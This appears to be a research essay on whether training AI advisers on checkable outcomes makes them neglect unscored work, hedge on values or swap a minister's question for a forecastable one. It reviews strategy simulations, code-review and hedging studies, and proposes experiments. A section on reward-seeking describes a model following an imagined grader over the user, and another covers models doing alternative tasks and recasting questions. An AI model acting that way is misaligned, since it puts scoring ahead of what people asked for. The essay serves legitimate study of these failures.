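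OpenForecaster, the trained Qwen3-32B and the models they started from are all public, so researchers could compare a trained and an untrained copy on the rent freeze without any new training. Housing experts could judge the replies without seeing the forecasts or knowing which model wrote them.

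## How released models do on work that scores capture poorly

The forecasters in those experiments only answered questions that somebody could score. Companies' released models do a wider range of work, and several teams have compared them on business strategy and software maintenance, where automatic checks miss much of what matters. These comparisons can reveal a weakness, but they make it hard to tell what caused it, because a company may change a model's size, training data, human ratings and automatic rewards all at once between releases.

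### Thirty-four models run a battery company

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, had 34 language models play Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player manages a fictional battery maker for eight years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a new technology, the supercapacitor, about 20%. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a limited research budget between the two.

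Around the fourth year, foreign competition reduces sales of the old battery whatever the player does. Supercapacitor sales may then grow quickly, but only if the player has already funded several years of research without a return. A player who ignores the new technology can earn good profits for eight years and still end up with a weaker company. One who invests heavily in it too early may run out of money. The minister faces a similar trade-off between relief for tenants now and the number of flats in 2036. The simulation, however, runs through its eight years quickly, so researchers can see how each strategy turns out.

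The models received the same figures and news as human players and replied each year with 14 numbers and an explanation. Because teaching materials describe how to win the simulation, Allen and McDonald renamed the company, its products and its markets. Four of six models described the simulation in detail when asked about it by its real name, but none gave useful advice when asked about the renamed version.

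The main measure is a composite of total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, supercapacitors. Each is scored from 0 for the worst run in the data to 1 for the best, and the composite is the average of the three scores. Total revenue excludes final-year supercapacitor sales so that they aren't counted twice. For comparison, Allen and McDonald collected the first attempts of 249 MBA students, who averaged $62.1 million in total profit on about $1.3 billion in revenue.

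Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the student average. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then fell below the students, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 at the end of 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned high profits but very little from supercapacitors. In one explanation, GPT-5 proposed pausing all research on the new technology because of its long lead times.

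Up to o4-mini, models that scored higher on the science test GPQA Diamond also tended to run the company better. Among the latest models, those with higher science scores tended to run it worse. The relationship between ratings on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and how well models ran the company leveled off or reversed.

### What the ranking depends on

The students had some advantages. They were taking a course on this kind of dilemma, so they probably expected the new technology to matter. They also played at home, and Allen and McDonald can't rule out that some in the later years used AI.

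The weights are a bigger concern. The standard prompt asked the models to make strategic decisions without mentioning whether profit or growth mattered more, but the composite gives profit only a third of the weight. The rest goes to total revenue and supercapacitor revenue, which overlap (their correlation across models is 0.76). For example, a cautious model might score 0.9 for profit, 0.4 for total revenue and 0.1 for supercapacitor revenue, while a balanced one scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. With equal weights, the balanced model wins by 0.63 to 0.47. If profit counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, the cautious model wins by 0.64 to 0.62. An owner who planned to close the company after eight years might reasonably prefer the cautious one. Allen and McDonald warn against reading the composite without its three parts. The finding that GPT-5 earned high profits but little from supercapacitors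 doesn't depend on the weights.

The simulation's firing rules also affect the results. It fires a manager whose unit sales fall 50% short of forecast in any year, or who loses money three years in a row. Some newer models were fired early, which lowered their total revenue, so Allen and McDonald repeated the test without firing. GPT-5 and o3 again had high profits and low supercapacitor revenue, but the newer GPT-5.2 came first, and o3-mini did noticeably worse than before.

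That second change undermines the obvious reading of the main ranking. Much of o3-mini's success had come from careful pricing, which kept it from being fired. In many runs it put very little research money into supercapacitors and still finished with about $50 million in revenue from them. So the winner of the main test was not a good example of patient investment, and one of the newest models won the other version.

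The ranking of the models also changed with the prompt. In a further test, the prompt told them to maximize revenue from the new technology while keeping existing markets profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still trailed the smaller models' best results with the standard prompt. Those smaller models now overspent on supercapacitors, and the simulation fired them much earlier. Newer models generally did better than older ones with this prompt, although the average score was lower. Allen and McDonald suspect that the newer models follow instructions more literally. Such an adviser might treat a minister's request to "keep rents down" as her whole objective.

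These results all come from one simulation with fixed rules. *BBB Benchmark*, the project's results page, describes steady improvement followed by a regression, but the newest models in the paper date from late 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

### Whether verifiable rewards caused the decline

Allen and McDonald conclude that progress on science and chat benchmarks no longer predicts progress in strategy. They tentatively suggest that tuning models for coding, chat and science may have made them worse at handling uncertainty. The study didn't test the more specific explanation that verifiable rewards in mathematics and programming caused the decline, because it compared finished models and had no control over their training.

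Its results also make a simple version of that explanation hard to accept. The two best performers, o3-mini and o4-mini, are reasoning models, a type that companies train heavily on problems with checkable answers. The paper gives o4-mini and o3 the same date, April 16, 2025. They presumably had similar training, yet o4-mini beat the students and the larger o3 didn't. If verifiable rewards harm long-run planning, something else must determine when the harm appears. Caution learned from human ratings, or a more literal reading of instructions, would explain the results about as well.

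Even if the link were proven, it would apply only to rewards for solving mathematics problems and writing code. Rewards for predicting events might affect strategy differently, because forecasting at least gives a model practice with uncertainty.

### Code that passes its tests but needs more work

Programming offers a cleaner comparison because researchers can apply both an automatic test and human judgment to the same piece of work. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, argued in August 2025 that if companies increasingly train models on work that software can check, the models should become better at that work than at other work.

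METR's *Research Update* gave 18 tasks from two open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 38% of attempts, the agent's code passed the original human programmer's tests. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged that none was fit to add to the project without more work. Four of the 15 had passed those tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that fixing a passing attempt would take 26 minutes on average, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours.

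Code that failed the tests had these faults about as often as code that passed. For instance, documentation was inadequate in 89% of failing attempts and 75% of passing ones. This looks like the case in which rewarding the score leaves the unscored part roughly unchanged, but only four attempts passed, so the figures are very weak evidence.

In a much larger follow-up in March 2026, METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 changes written by five models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

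After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Automatic test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than scores based on the maintainers' decisions.

The trend matters more than the gap for the neglect claim. The score based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but METR regards this as weak evidence. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so there may be no real difference. Code quality improved in some newer models. It accounted for most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. In these results, the untested part of the work lagged behind the tested part but didn't generally get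 worse. METR doesn't consider the gap a fixed limit, since the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting might have helped.

### FrontierCode and the standards of maintainers

Newer benchmarks try to grade what the tests miss. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source maintainers write tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* explains that the maintainers identified "blocker" criteria, which a change must meet for them to accept it. A change that fails any of these scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score on the remaining criteria.

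Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, puts more emphasis on thoroughness, meaning that a model should meet requirements that the request doesn't state but a careful programmer would infer. For example, if a user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the model should fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
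| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Even the best of these models earned less than half of the available credit on the new version.

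The eight models in the table were within 11 points of each other on the earlier version but are spread over 28 points on the new one. The new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 67% more files, so unstated requirements can't be the only reason for the wider spread. Still, models that score alike on an easier test can evidently differ widely on a harder one. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made more progress than their competitors on work that ordinary tests capture poorly, though we can't tell from the scores which part of their training was responsible.

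FrontierCode works because experienced maintainers can write down much of what they look for. Even so, maintainers often disagree. METR found that they approved only 68% of code that their own projects had merged. Housing experts would probably agree even less about whether a memo gives fair consideration to tenants and future renters.

### Advice that favors the long term

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, asked seven leading models to choose between two options in seven standard business dilemmas, with 50 runs for each model. The models showed a near-universal preference for long-term over short-term performance, the opposite of what we would expect if newer models simply preferred quick results. They also favored distinctive products over cheap ones, and using technology to help workers over replacing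 them. The models disagreed only on whether to explore new markets or exploit the established business, the dilemma in the battery simulation. ChatGPT leaned heavily toward exploring.

Romasanta and colleagues attribute these preferences to fashionable business writing in the models' training data, and call the result "trendslop." A consistent preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since long-term investment may suit most companies, and the experiment had no outcomes to check the advice against. The more troubling result is that the advice depended so little on the company. In more than 15,000 trials with ChatGPT, changing the industry and adding detail shifted the share of favored answers by only 11% on average. In five of the dilemmas, reversing the order of the options, which is irrelevant to strategy, reduced the share of favored answers by 19%.

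GPT-5 was among the models in both this study and the battery simulation. Models favored the long term when asked about strategy in general terms, but GPT-5 cut long-run research when given prices, a budget and the possibility of dismissal. Although the two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, the contrast suggests a risk for the minister, whose adviser could write eloquently about future renters and then recommend a budget that does nothing for them. A researcher would need to compare the adviser's stated priorities with its specific recommendations to detect this.

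When Romasanta and colleagues let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended pursuing both options. They call this the "hybrid trap," because a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up as neither. But in the battery simulation, the best results usually come from investing in both technologies. So a recommendation to do both can be an evasion or the right answer, and a researcher can't tell which from the wording alone.

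### Predicting which ventures raise money

The models that neglected supercapacitors were excellent at a different strategic task. For *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) selected 30 technology ventures that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted, for every pair, which venture would raise more. The researchers turned these predictions into a ranking and measured its correlation with the final sums, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect ranking.

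Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.74, and most of the GPT-5 models scored about 0.7. Three investors with MBA training ranked the same ventures and scored between 0.04 and 0.45. A ranking built from the choices of 346 managers scored 0.19. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with 67% for the best investor.

Thirty ventures is a small sample, and the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. On a second sample of 26 ventures, the models' correlations were slightly lower, but the GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro were again among the best. It is also unclear which measure of success is best. The managers ranked the ventures poorly overall, but their top five raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's top five raised only 50% as much.

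Csaszar and colleagues call this skill strategic foresight, but their question resolves within weeks, with a sum of money that anyone can look up. Their result therefore fits the worry about quickly checkable questions rather well, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were very good at a short-run forecast and poor at a long-run investment. But the difference might also arise because the Kickstarter prompt contained one clear question, whereas the simulation left each model to choose its own goal. GPT-5 might have predicted demand for supercapacitors well and still put profit first. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking for a long-run demand forecast before the model sets its first research budget.

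The two studies also differ on whether other test scores predict performance. Among 19 models, those with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions with known answers, made better Kickstarter forecasts. Coding scores had no significant relationship with forecast accuracy. The newest models had higher science scores than earlier ones but did worse in the battery simulation. Skill at checkable exam questions may therefore help with some strategic judgments but be a poor predictor of others.

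A good forecasting record could still lead organizations to trust models with judgments that are harder to score. Zenger (2026), in *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue*, summarizes the editors' view that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest. On that view, a housing ministry would probably start with rent forecasts. If those turned out well, officials might ask the same system about the next ten years of housing supply, even though accurate rent forecasts wouldn't show whether its advice on supply was good.

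## Whether models hedge on values or answer a more checkable question

A minister who trusts an adviser's rent forecasts may next ask it whether to extend the rent freeze. The adviser could make a recommendation, hedge, or recast the question as something it can forecast. Researchers have often measured how released chatbots hedge on politics, but not to study the effects of training on outcomes, and they have hardly studied recasting.

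### From "Should we extend it?" to the median rent in June

An adviser can recast a question in small steps that each look reasonable. Suppose the minister asks whether to extend the rent freeze, and the adviser instead answers whether an extension would keep rents affordable. Evidence bears directly on this new question, and people who disagree about what landlords and tenants owe each other could still agree on the answer. But the adviser has left out the harm to owners and future renters, and every alternative to a freeze, such as a housing allowance for poor tenants. The minister could agree that an extension would keep rents affordable and still consistently oppose it.

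"Affordable" is still too vague to score, so the adviser may turn to "Will median advertised rent rise less than 3% by June?" This question has a date, a number and a published source, so a developer can compute a Brier score for the adviser's forecast. But it leaves out incomes. A tenant who earns 3,000 a month and pays 1,000 in rent spends 33.3% of her income on it. If her rent rises by 2% and her income doesn't change, the share rises to 34.0%. If her rent rises by 4% and her income by 6%, the share falls to 32.7%. If median rent rose by the same percentages as hers, the answer would be Yes in the first case and No in the second, although she is better off in the second.

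The June question also concerns different people, because advertised rents matter to those looking for a flat, while the freeze protects those who already have one. The studies that Canada's housing agency reviewed found that rents on uncontrolled homes grow faster when other homes are under rent control. An extension of the freeze could therefore protect sitting tenants as the minister intended and still push the median advertised rent up by more than 3%.

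Answering the June question is a fair part of the advice if the adviser explains which part of the decision it bears on and then returns to what the minister asked. It helps to check whether a different forecast would change the recommendation. Suppose she has already decided, based on her own view of fairness, to extend the freeze unless advertised rents are likely to rise by 3% or more. Then the forecast is nearly all she needs, and an adviser that gives only the forecast has not recast her question. But if she would extend the freeze whatever happens by June, the forecast has no bearing on her decision. So a reader has to know what the person was trying to decide to tell whether the adviser recast the question.

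### The human parallel and the missing test

The psychologists Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed that people also often answer a difficult question with the answer to an easier one. They called this attribute substitution. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) gives the example of a professor who is asked how likely a job candidate is to get tenure and instead says how impressive the candidate's talk was.

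Attribute substitution is an imperfect parallel because people switch to a question whose answer comes quickly to mind, while outcome-scored training would favor a question that a developer can score. A developer could score a forecast of the median rent in June, which takes work to make, but not an answer to "Do I like landlords?", which comes to mind quickly. Attribute substitution shows that a capable adviser can answer the wrong question without noticing, but it gives no particular reason to expect a model to drift toward checkable questions.

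*Capturing Failures* looked for attribute substitution in Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Each of 90 prompts asked for a program that did one thing but had a name suggesting another, such as a program called "product_plus_2" that should add its inputs. The researchers checked whether Codex had followed the name instead of the instruction. A program that fits the name is as easy to check as one that fits the instruction, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a preference for checkable questions.

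There seems to be no published test of whether language models turn political questions into more checkable ones. Two recent studies come fairly close. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified how 16 models respond when they don't do what a user requested. Gemini 2.5 Pro stood out for doing an alternative task in 67% of such responses and only offering one in 13%. This shows that a model can readily do a different task from the one requested, but not that it prefers alternatives that are easier to check.

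*XYBench* (2026) covers cases where a model should answer a different question from the one asked. It separates what users say they want from what they need, and tests whether models respond to the need. A minister who asks how to enforce the freeze on flats that owners have turned into holiday lets may need to hear that the law doesn't cover holiday lets. An adviser that tells her so helps her by changing the question. A test for recasting would have to penalize only changes that make the answer less useful for the user's decision.

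### How often models take a position

Hedging is much better documented than answering a more checkable question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, the supposed user revealed an opinion through small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI models judged whether each answer took a position. Answers that described both sides without endorsing either counted as refusals, so the refusal figures are a reasonable measure of hedging.

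| System | Took no position on abortion | Took no position on pineapple pizza | Same, when the user had revealed no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 6% | 90% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 58% | 89% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 27% | 97% |

Timoneda included the pizza question to test whether the systems could take sides when nothing was at stake. They could, so Timoneda concludes that they hold back on politics because of a policy, not because they are unable to take sides. That seems right for Claude and Grok, but it is less clear for DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma, which usually declined to choose even a pizza topping until the user had expressed a preference. However, the two judges often disagreed about those answers.

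The conversations also covered climate change and the morality of Nazism, and Timoneda reports that five of the six systems held firm on both for every user. No future event will settle whether Nazism was evil or pineapple belongs on pizza, yet most of the systems were willing to answer. Their reluctance seems to depend much more on how controversial a question is than on whether anyone could check the answer. If training on checkable tasks had taught these models to be vague whenever checking is impossible, we would expect them to be vague about Nazism too.

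A definite answer isn't necessarily evidence of good judgment either. GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position on abortion, but its position varied with the user's politics. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. If a minister had revealed sympathy for tenants, a system might clearly recommend that she extend the freeze but give her opponent a different recommendation.

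Models hedge far less when users ask for help with a task instead of an opinion. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) asked models to write about issues in Sweden's 2026 election, and only 1,301 of 146,350 outputs (0.9%) were refusals. Mistral refused 0.1% of the time and Claude 0.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Timoneda's, because the study graded the direction and strength of each text separately and presumably didn't count balanced texts as refusals.

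Background information can affect whether a model takes a position as much as the task does. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models to vote on Swiss referendums. Gemini refused 98% of the time when given a brief question in German, but only 13% of the time when given the full context. An adviser given a complete housing brief might therefore take a position much more readily than one given a single sentence.

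Counts of outright refusals can miss much of how models limit their help. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models answering in Chinese tended to restrict political help by deflecting or giving qualified assistance instead of refusing. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured refusals and caveats separately.

| Model | Refused to help | Volunteered caveats or counterarguments when asked for one side |
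|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 37% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 30% |

Grok refused most often but gave fewer unprompted caveats than GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini. A researcher who counted only refusals would misjudge which model hedges most.

### Developers train models to be even-handed

A simpler explanation for much of this hedging is that companies want it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from five political angles. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason.

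If the minister's question were in that test, answering "I would extend it" would probably lose points as a political opinion, and declining to discuss rent freezes would lose points as a refusal. The safest reply would present both sides fairly without choosing between them, which would look like hedging to a minister who wanted a recommendation. OpenAI built the test to help train its models as well as to evaluate them, and reports that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models.

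Anthropic also publishes an even-handedness score, based on a test that Timoneda describes as paired prompts requesting opposing positions. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, training aimed at political balance raised one model's even-handedness from 82% to 98% and eliminated its refusals, while its rate of volunteering caveats rose only from 39% to 43%.

In October 2026, OpenAI made its policy more specific by revising its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model can now take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document. If the minister asks for a recommendation and gets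 only a survey of opinions, the cause could be a habit left over from earlier training, or the model may have misjudged what she wanted.

Company policy only partly explains whether a model takes a position. OpenAI penalizes models for voicing political opinions, yet GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion far more often than any other system in Timoneda's study. One possible reason is that Timoneda's users chatted first and then pressed for a direct answer, while OpenAI's test uses single questions.

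Still, the policy makes hedging almost useless as evidence about outcome-scored training. Suppose ordinary chatbots hedge on 90% of contested questions and outcome-scored advisers would hedge on all of them. An outcome-scored adviser would then be only 1.1 times as likely to hedge as an ordinary chatbot. Replacing a question about values with a forecast would be better evidence, because the published descriptions of these policies don't call for it. It also falls short of the Model Spec's leading value, which is faithfulness to what people intend.

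### Models that represent their grader

Training on whole memos could favor recasting because easy predictions score better, even if the model doesn't know it is being scored. Recasting could also come from "reward-seeking", in which a model forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies this behavior. In one of its examples, a user asks for a random odd number, while a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should output an even number and answers 4.

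To measure this, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that graders reward one coding style and that another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the first style. If the first copy uses it in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both parties would show no gap.

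They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In honesty tests, what the model believed the grader rewarded affected its willingness to break a promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

If an adviser like this believed that its grader could score only dated predictions, it might fill its memos with them, and it might keep doing so in a minister's office, where nobody is scoring anything. Højmark and colleagues tested coding style and honesty, in versions of a model that OpenAI had not yet trained for safety, so their results don't show that this happens with advice. Their method could test the idea quite directly. One copy of a model would read that graders reward checkable forecasts while ministers want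 recommendations, another would read the reverse, and researchers would then ask both about the rent freeze.

### Whether an adviser should leave values to the minister

Many people would say an AI adviser should stay out of value judgments, and that training it only on outcomes is therefore about right. Voters can remove a minister who favors sitting tenants over newcomers, but not a language model. Civil servants in many countries work under a similar rule, advising ministers but leaving the decisions to them.

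The case is stronger for AI than for a human official. A human adviser with odd views about landlords affects one ministry, but a popular model could tilt the decisions of many governments in the same direction at once, and its developer could change that tilt with an update. Timoneda found such a change in Grok, whose older version accommodated liberal users on abortion and whose newer version accommodated only conservatives. Timoneda also cites experiments in which conversations with AI changed people's views on policy, so a minister might adopt a model's values without examining them.

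In a related argument, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously, and cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for having models follow instructions. The new Spec, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns that a model undermines someone's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. On this view, a precise rent forecast followed by "the rest is for you to decide" is good advice, because it helps the minister where a machine has a measurable track record and leaves her the part for which she is accountable.

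I find this persuasive as an argument against advisers that push their own verdicts. It works less well as a defense of advisers that report only checkable facts, because someone has to choose the facts. An adviser can accurately report how many tenants would keep their homes, which makes an extension look attractive, or how many flats the country would lose, which makes the same extension look reckless. OpenAI notes in its work on political bias that one-sided framing and selective evidence can create bias even when each fact is correct.

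A preference for quickly checkable facts would itself tend to bias the adviser toward policies whose benefits come before their harms, even if it never expressed a political opinion. A rent freeze benefits sitting tenants immediately, while any loss of flats builds up over years. If the adviser forecasts only as far as June, it will count most of the benefit and miss most of the harm. Choosing the median rent over the rents that the poorest fifth of tenants pay is also partly a judgment about whose rent matters.

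Defenders of the division of labor can answer that the minister should choose the indicators herself. That would help, provided she knows which ones exist and what each leaves out, but she may need the adviser to tell her.

An adviser can be specific about values without making the choice for the minister. In the invented example from earlier, an extension keeps 30,000 more tenants in their homes and leaves the country with 5% fewer rental flats in ten years. If the country would otherwise have had two million rental flats, that is a loss of 100,000. Leaving owners aside, the adviser could tell the minister that an extension makes sense only if keeping one tenant in their home now matters more to her than about 3.3 flats in ten years' time. This leaves the weighing to her and seems compatible with the new Spec, under which models should point out overlooked consequences and help users reflect.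 Timoneda's judges would probably have counted it as a refusal, along with "reasonable people differ", because it endorses neither side. Existing measures of commitment can't distinguish a useful answer like this from an evasive one.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out whether outcome-scored training causes hedging or recasting, researchers need to vary only the training. They could make three copies of a model that can follow instructions but has had no special training on politics. The "approval" copy would be trained on ratings people give its memos right after reading them. The "outcome" copy would be rewarded for the accuracy of the predictions in its memos, checked against past events. The "untouched" copy would get no further training. All three would have the same length limit, and the two trained copies would train on the same policy questions.

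OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would be a convenient starting model because forecasters have already trained it on outcomes, but its existing restraint could hide part of the effect. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), it refused 21.1% of prompts about international conflicts outright, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b refused 0.7%.

The test questions should separate controversy from checkability, which usually go together in politics.

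| | Politically contested | Not contested |
|---|---|---|
| An event will settle it | Will building permits fall in the year after an extension? | Will the ministry publish its rent figures by June? |
| No event will settle it | Should the minister extend the freeze? | Should she warn tenants before it lapses? |

Training for even-handedness should make a model cautious about the contested questions, including the one about building permits. If outcome-scored training causes hedging, the copy trained that way should be vaguer than the other copies on any question that no event will settle, even an uncontested one like the question about warning tenants.

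Housing experts and former officials would judge the memos without knowing which copy wrote them. To detect substitution, one judge would read a memo without seeing the minister's question and write down the question it seems to answer. Another judge would compare that with the question the minister asked. For specificity on values, judges would mark whether the memo explains who gains, who loses and what the minister would have to believe to choose each option, not whether it takes a side. For relevance, former officials would say whether the memo could have changed their decision. Researchers should remove the stated probabilities before judges assess the passages on values, since percentages might reveal which copy wrote the memo.

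Some rules for marking evasive answers already exist. *RankJudge* (2026) generates flawed chatbot conversations for testing AI judges. Its definition of evasion includes giving a number for a minor result while glossing over the main one, and drifting to related material that misses the point. SemEval-2026 Task 6, a research competition on politicians' evasive answers, uses labels such as "clear non-reply" and "ambivalent".

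Automatic marking would be risky, however. The program in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) labeled a dozen clear non-replies as merely ambivalent. In one, from 1992, a politician refused to go into a question and then talked about the questioner's wish to assign blame. The program may have missed the refusal because so much other material surrounded it, and a recast memo would contain even more.

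If the untouched copy recast 10% of questions and the outcome copy 20%, about 200 memos from each would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. The researchers would also need to repeat each kind of training several times, because two runs of the same training can produce models that behave differently.

If the outcome copy recast questions clearly more often than both the approval copy and the untouched copy, outcome-scored training would be the likely cause. If the approval copy recast them just as often, the cause would more likely be something both kinds of training share, such as practice at writing short policy memos. If the outcome copy neither recast nor hedged more than the untouched copy, that would be strong evidence against both claims, at least for memos like these.

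A fourth copy would be useful, trained on outcomes but only on forecasting questions that the researchers had written. It would have no chance to learn to pick easy questions. If it answered the minister's question and the memo-trained copy didn't, developers could avoid much of the problem by writing the training questions themselves.

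## Attempts to score the parts of advice that never resolve

Developers who write the training questions themselves still have to decide what to ask, and the questions that matter most to a minister resolve late or never. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) address this trade-off between rigor and relevance for threats to human survival, such as engineered pandemics, where waiting for the outcome would defeat the purpose. They propose combining questions that will certainly resolve but may not matter much with questions that clearly matter but that researchers can score only by comparing forecasters with one another.

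### A cluster for the ten-year housing question

Tetlock proposed clusters of short-run questions in which each question is closely related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to the other questions, so that every answer adds something new.

Suppose the minister wants to know whether the country will have fewer rental flats in 2036 than in 2026, and her adviser initially estimates a 40% chance that it will. Three questions that resolve within a year might help. The figures are again invented.

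| Event within a year | Chance if the rental stock will shrink by 2036 | Chance if it won't |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for new rental buildings fall by 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Sales of rental flats to owner-occupiers rise by 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Landlords spend less on repairs | 30% | 25% |

The adviser starts with odds of 0.4 to 0.6 and multiplies them by the ratio of the two chances for each event that happens. If all three happen, the odds become

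(0.4/0.6) × (0.6/0.3) × (0.5/0.2) × (0.3/0.25) = 4

which is a probability of 80%. If none of them happens, the same calculation with the chances of each event *not* happening gives 18%. A good cluster could therefore change a ten-year forecast considerably after one year.

The multiplication assumes that the events are independent once we know whether the stock will shrink. If permits and sales both respond to a rise in interest rates, the adviser has counted the same news twice. Leaving out permits lowers the 80% to 67%.

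The more serious problem is that training can reward the adviser for forecasting permits, but not for choosing permits as an indicator or for the percentages in the table, which now contain most of the long-run judgment. A developer could estimate those percentages from cities that froze rents decades ago, if there are enough such cities with good records. Otherwise that judgment is still unscored, and the cluster makes it harder to see.

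Some evidence suggests that breaking a question into subquestions helps when the answer comes soon. Bosse and colleagues had a forecasting system work through subquestions, and its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Those questions resolved within about ten weeks, so the result doesn't show that the method works over ten years.

### Conditional trees

A conditional tree puts questions in order, and forecasters estimate how each answer would change their forecasts for later questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose grading each question by an "Evidence Ratio", the gap between the average forecasts on the two branches divided by the typical disagreement within a branch. Suppose forecasters on average give a 60% chance of a smaller rental stock if permits fall and 35% if they don't, with standard deviations of 10 and 15 points. The ratio is 25/12.5 = 2. An unrelated question, such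 as whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, would have a ratio of about zero.

The ratio is higher for questions that would change minds and reduce disagreement. It doesn't measure whether minds would change in the right direction, so it would also be high for a question that everyone misinterprets in the same way.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried the approach in *Conditional Trees* on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which earlier events would change their forecasts, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view. The researchers combined these estimates into a "value of information", which is low if an event would change forecasts a lot but almost certainly won't happen.

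Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, but the best of them reached only 3.55% of the maximum possible value. The best question overall reached 6.34%, but it doesn't resolve until 2050. Choosing questions carefully helps, but these forecasters still didn't expect to learn much about 2100 by 2030. Housing may be an easier case, since builders need permits years before anyone can rent the flats.

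The method is also laborious. Twenty-four interviews produced 75 questions, and a training set needs thousands. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of the work.

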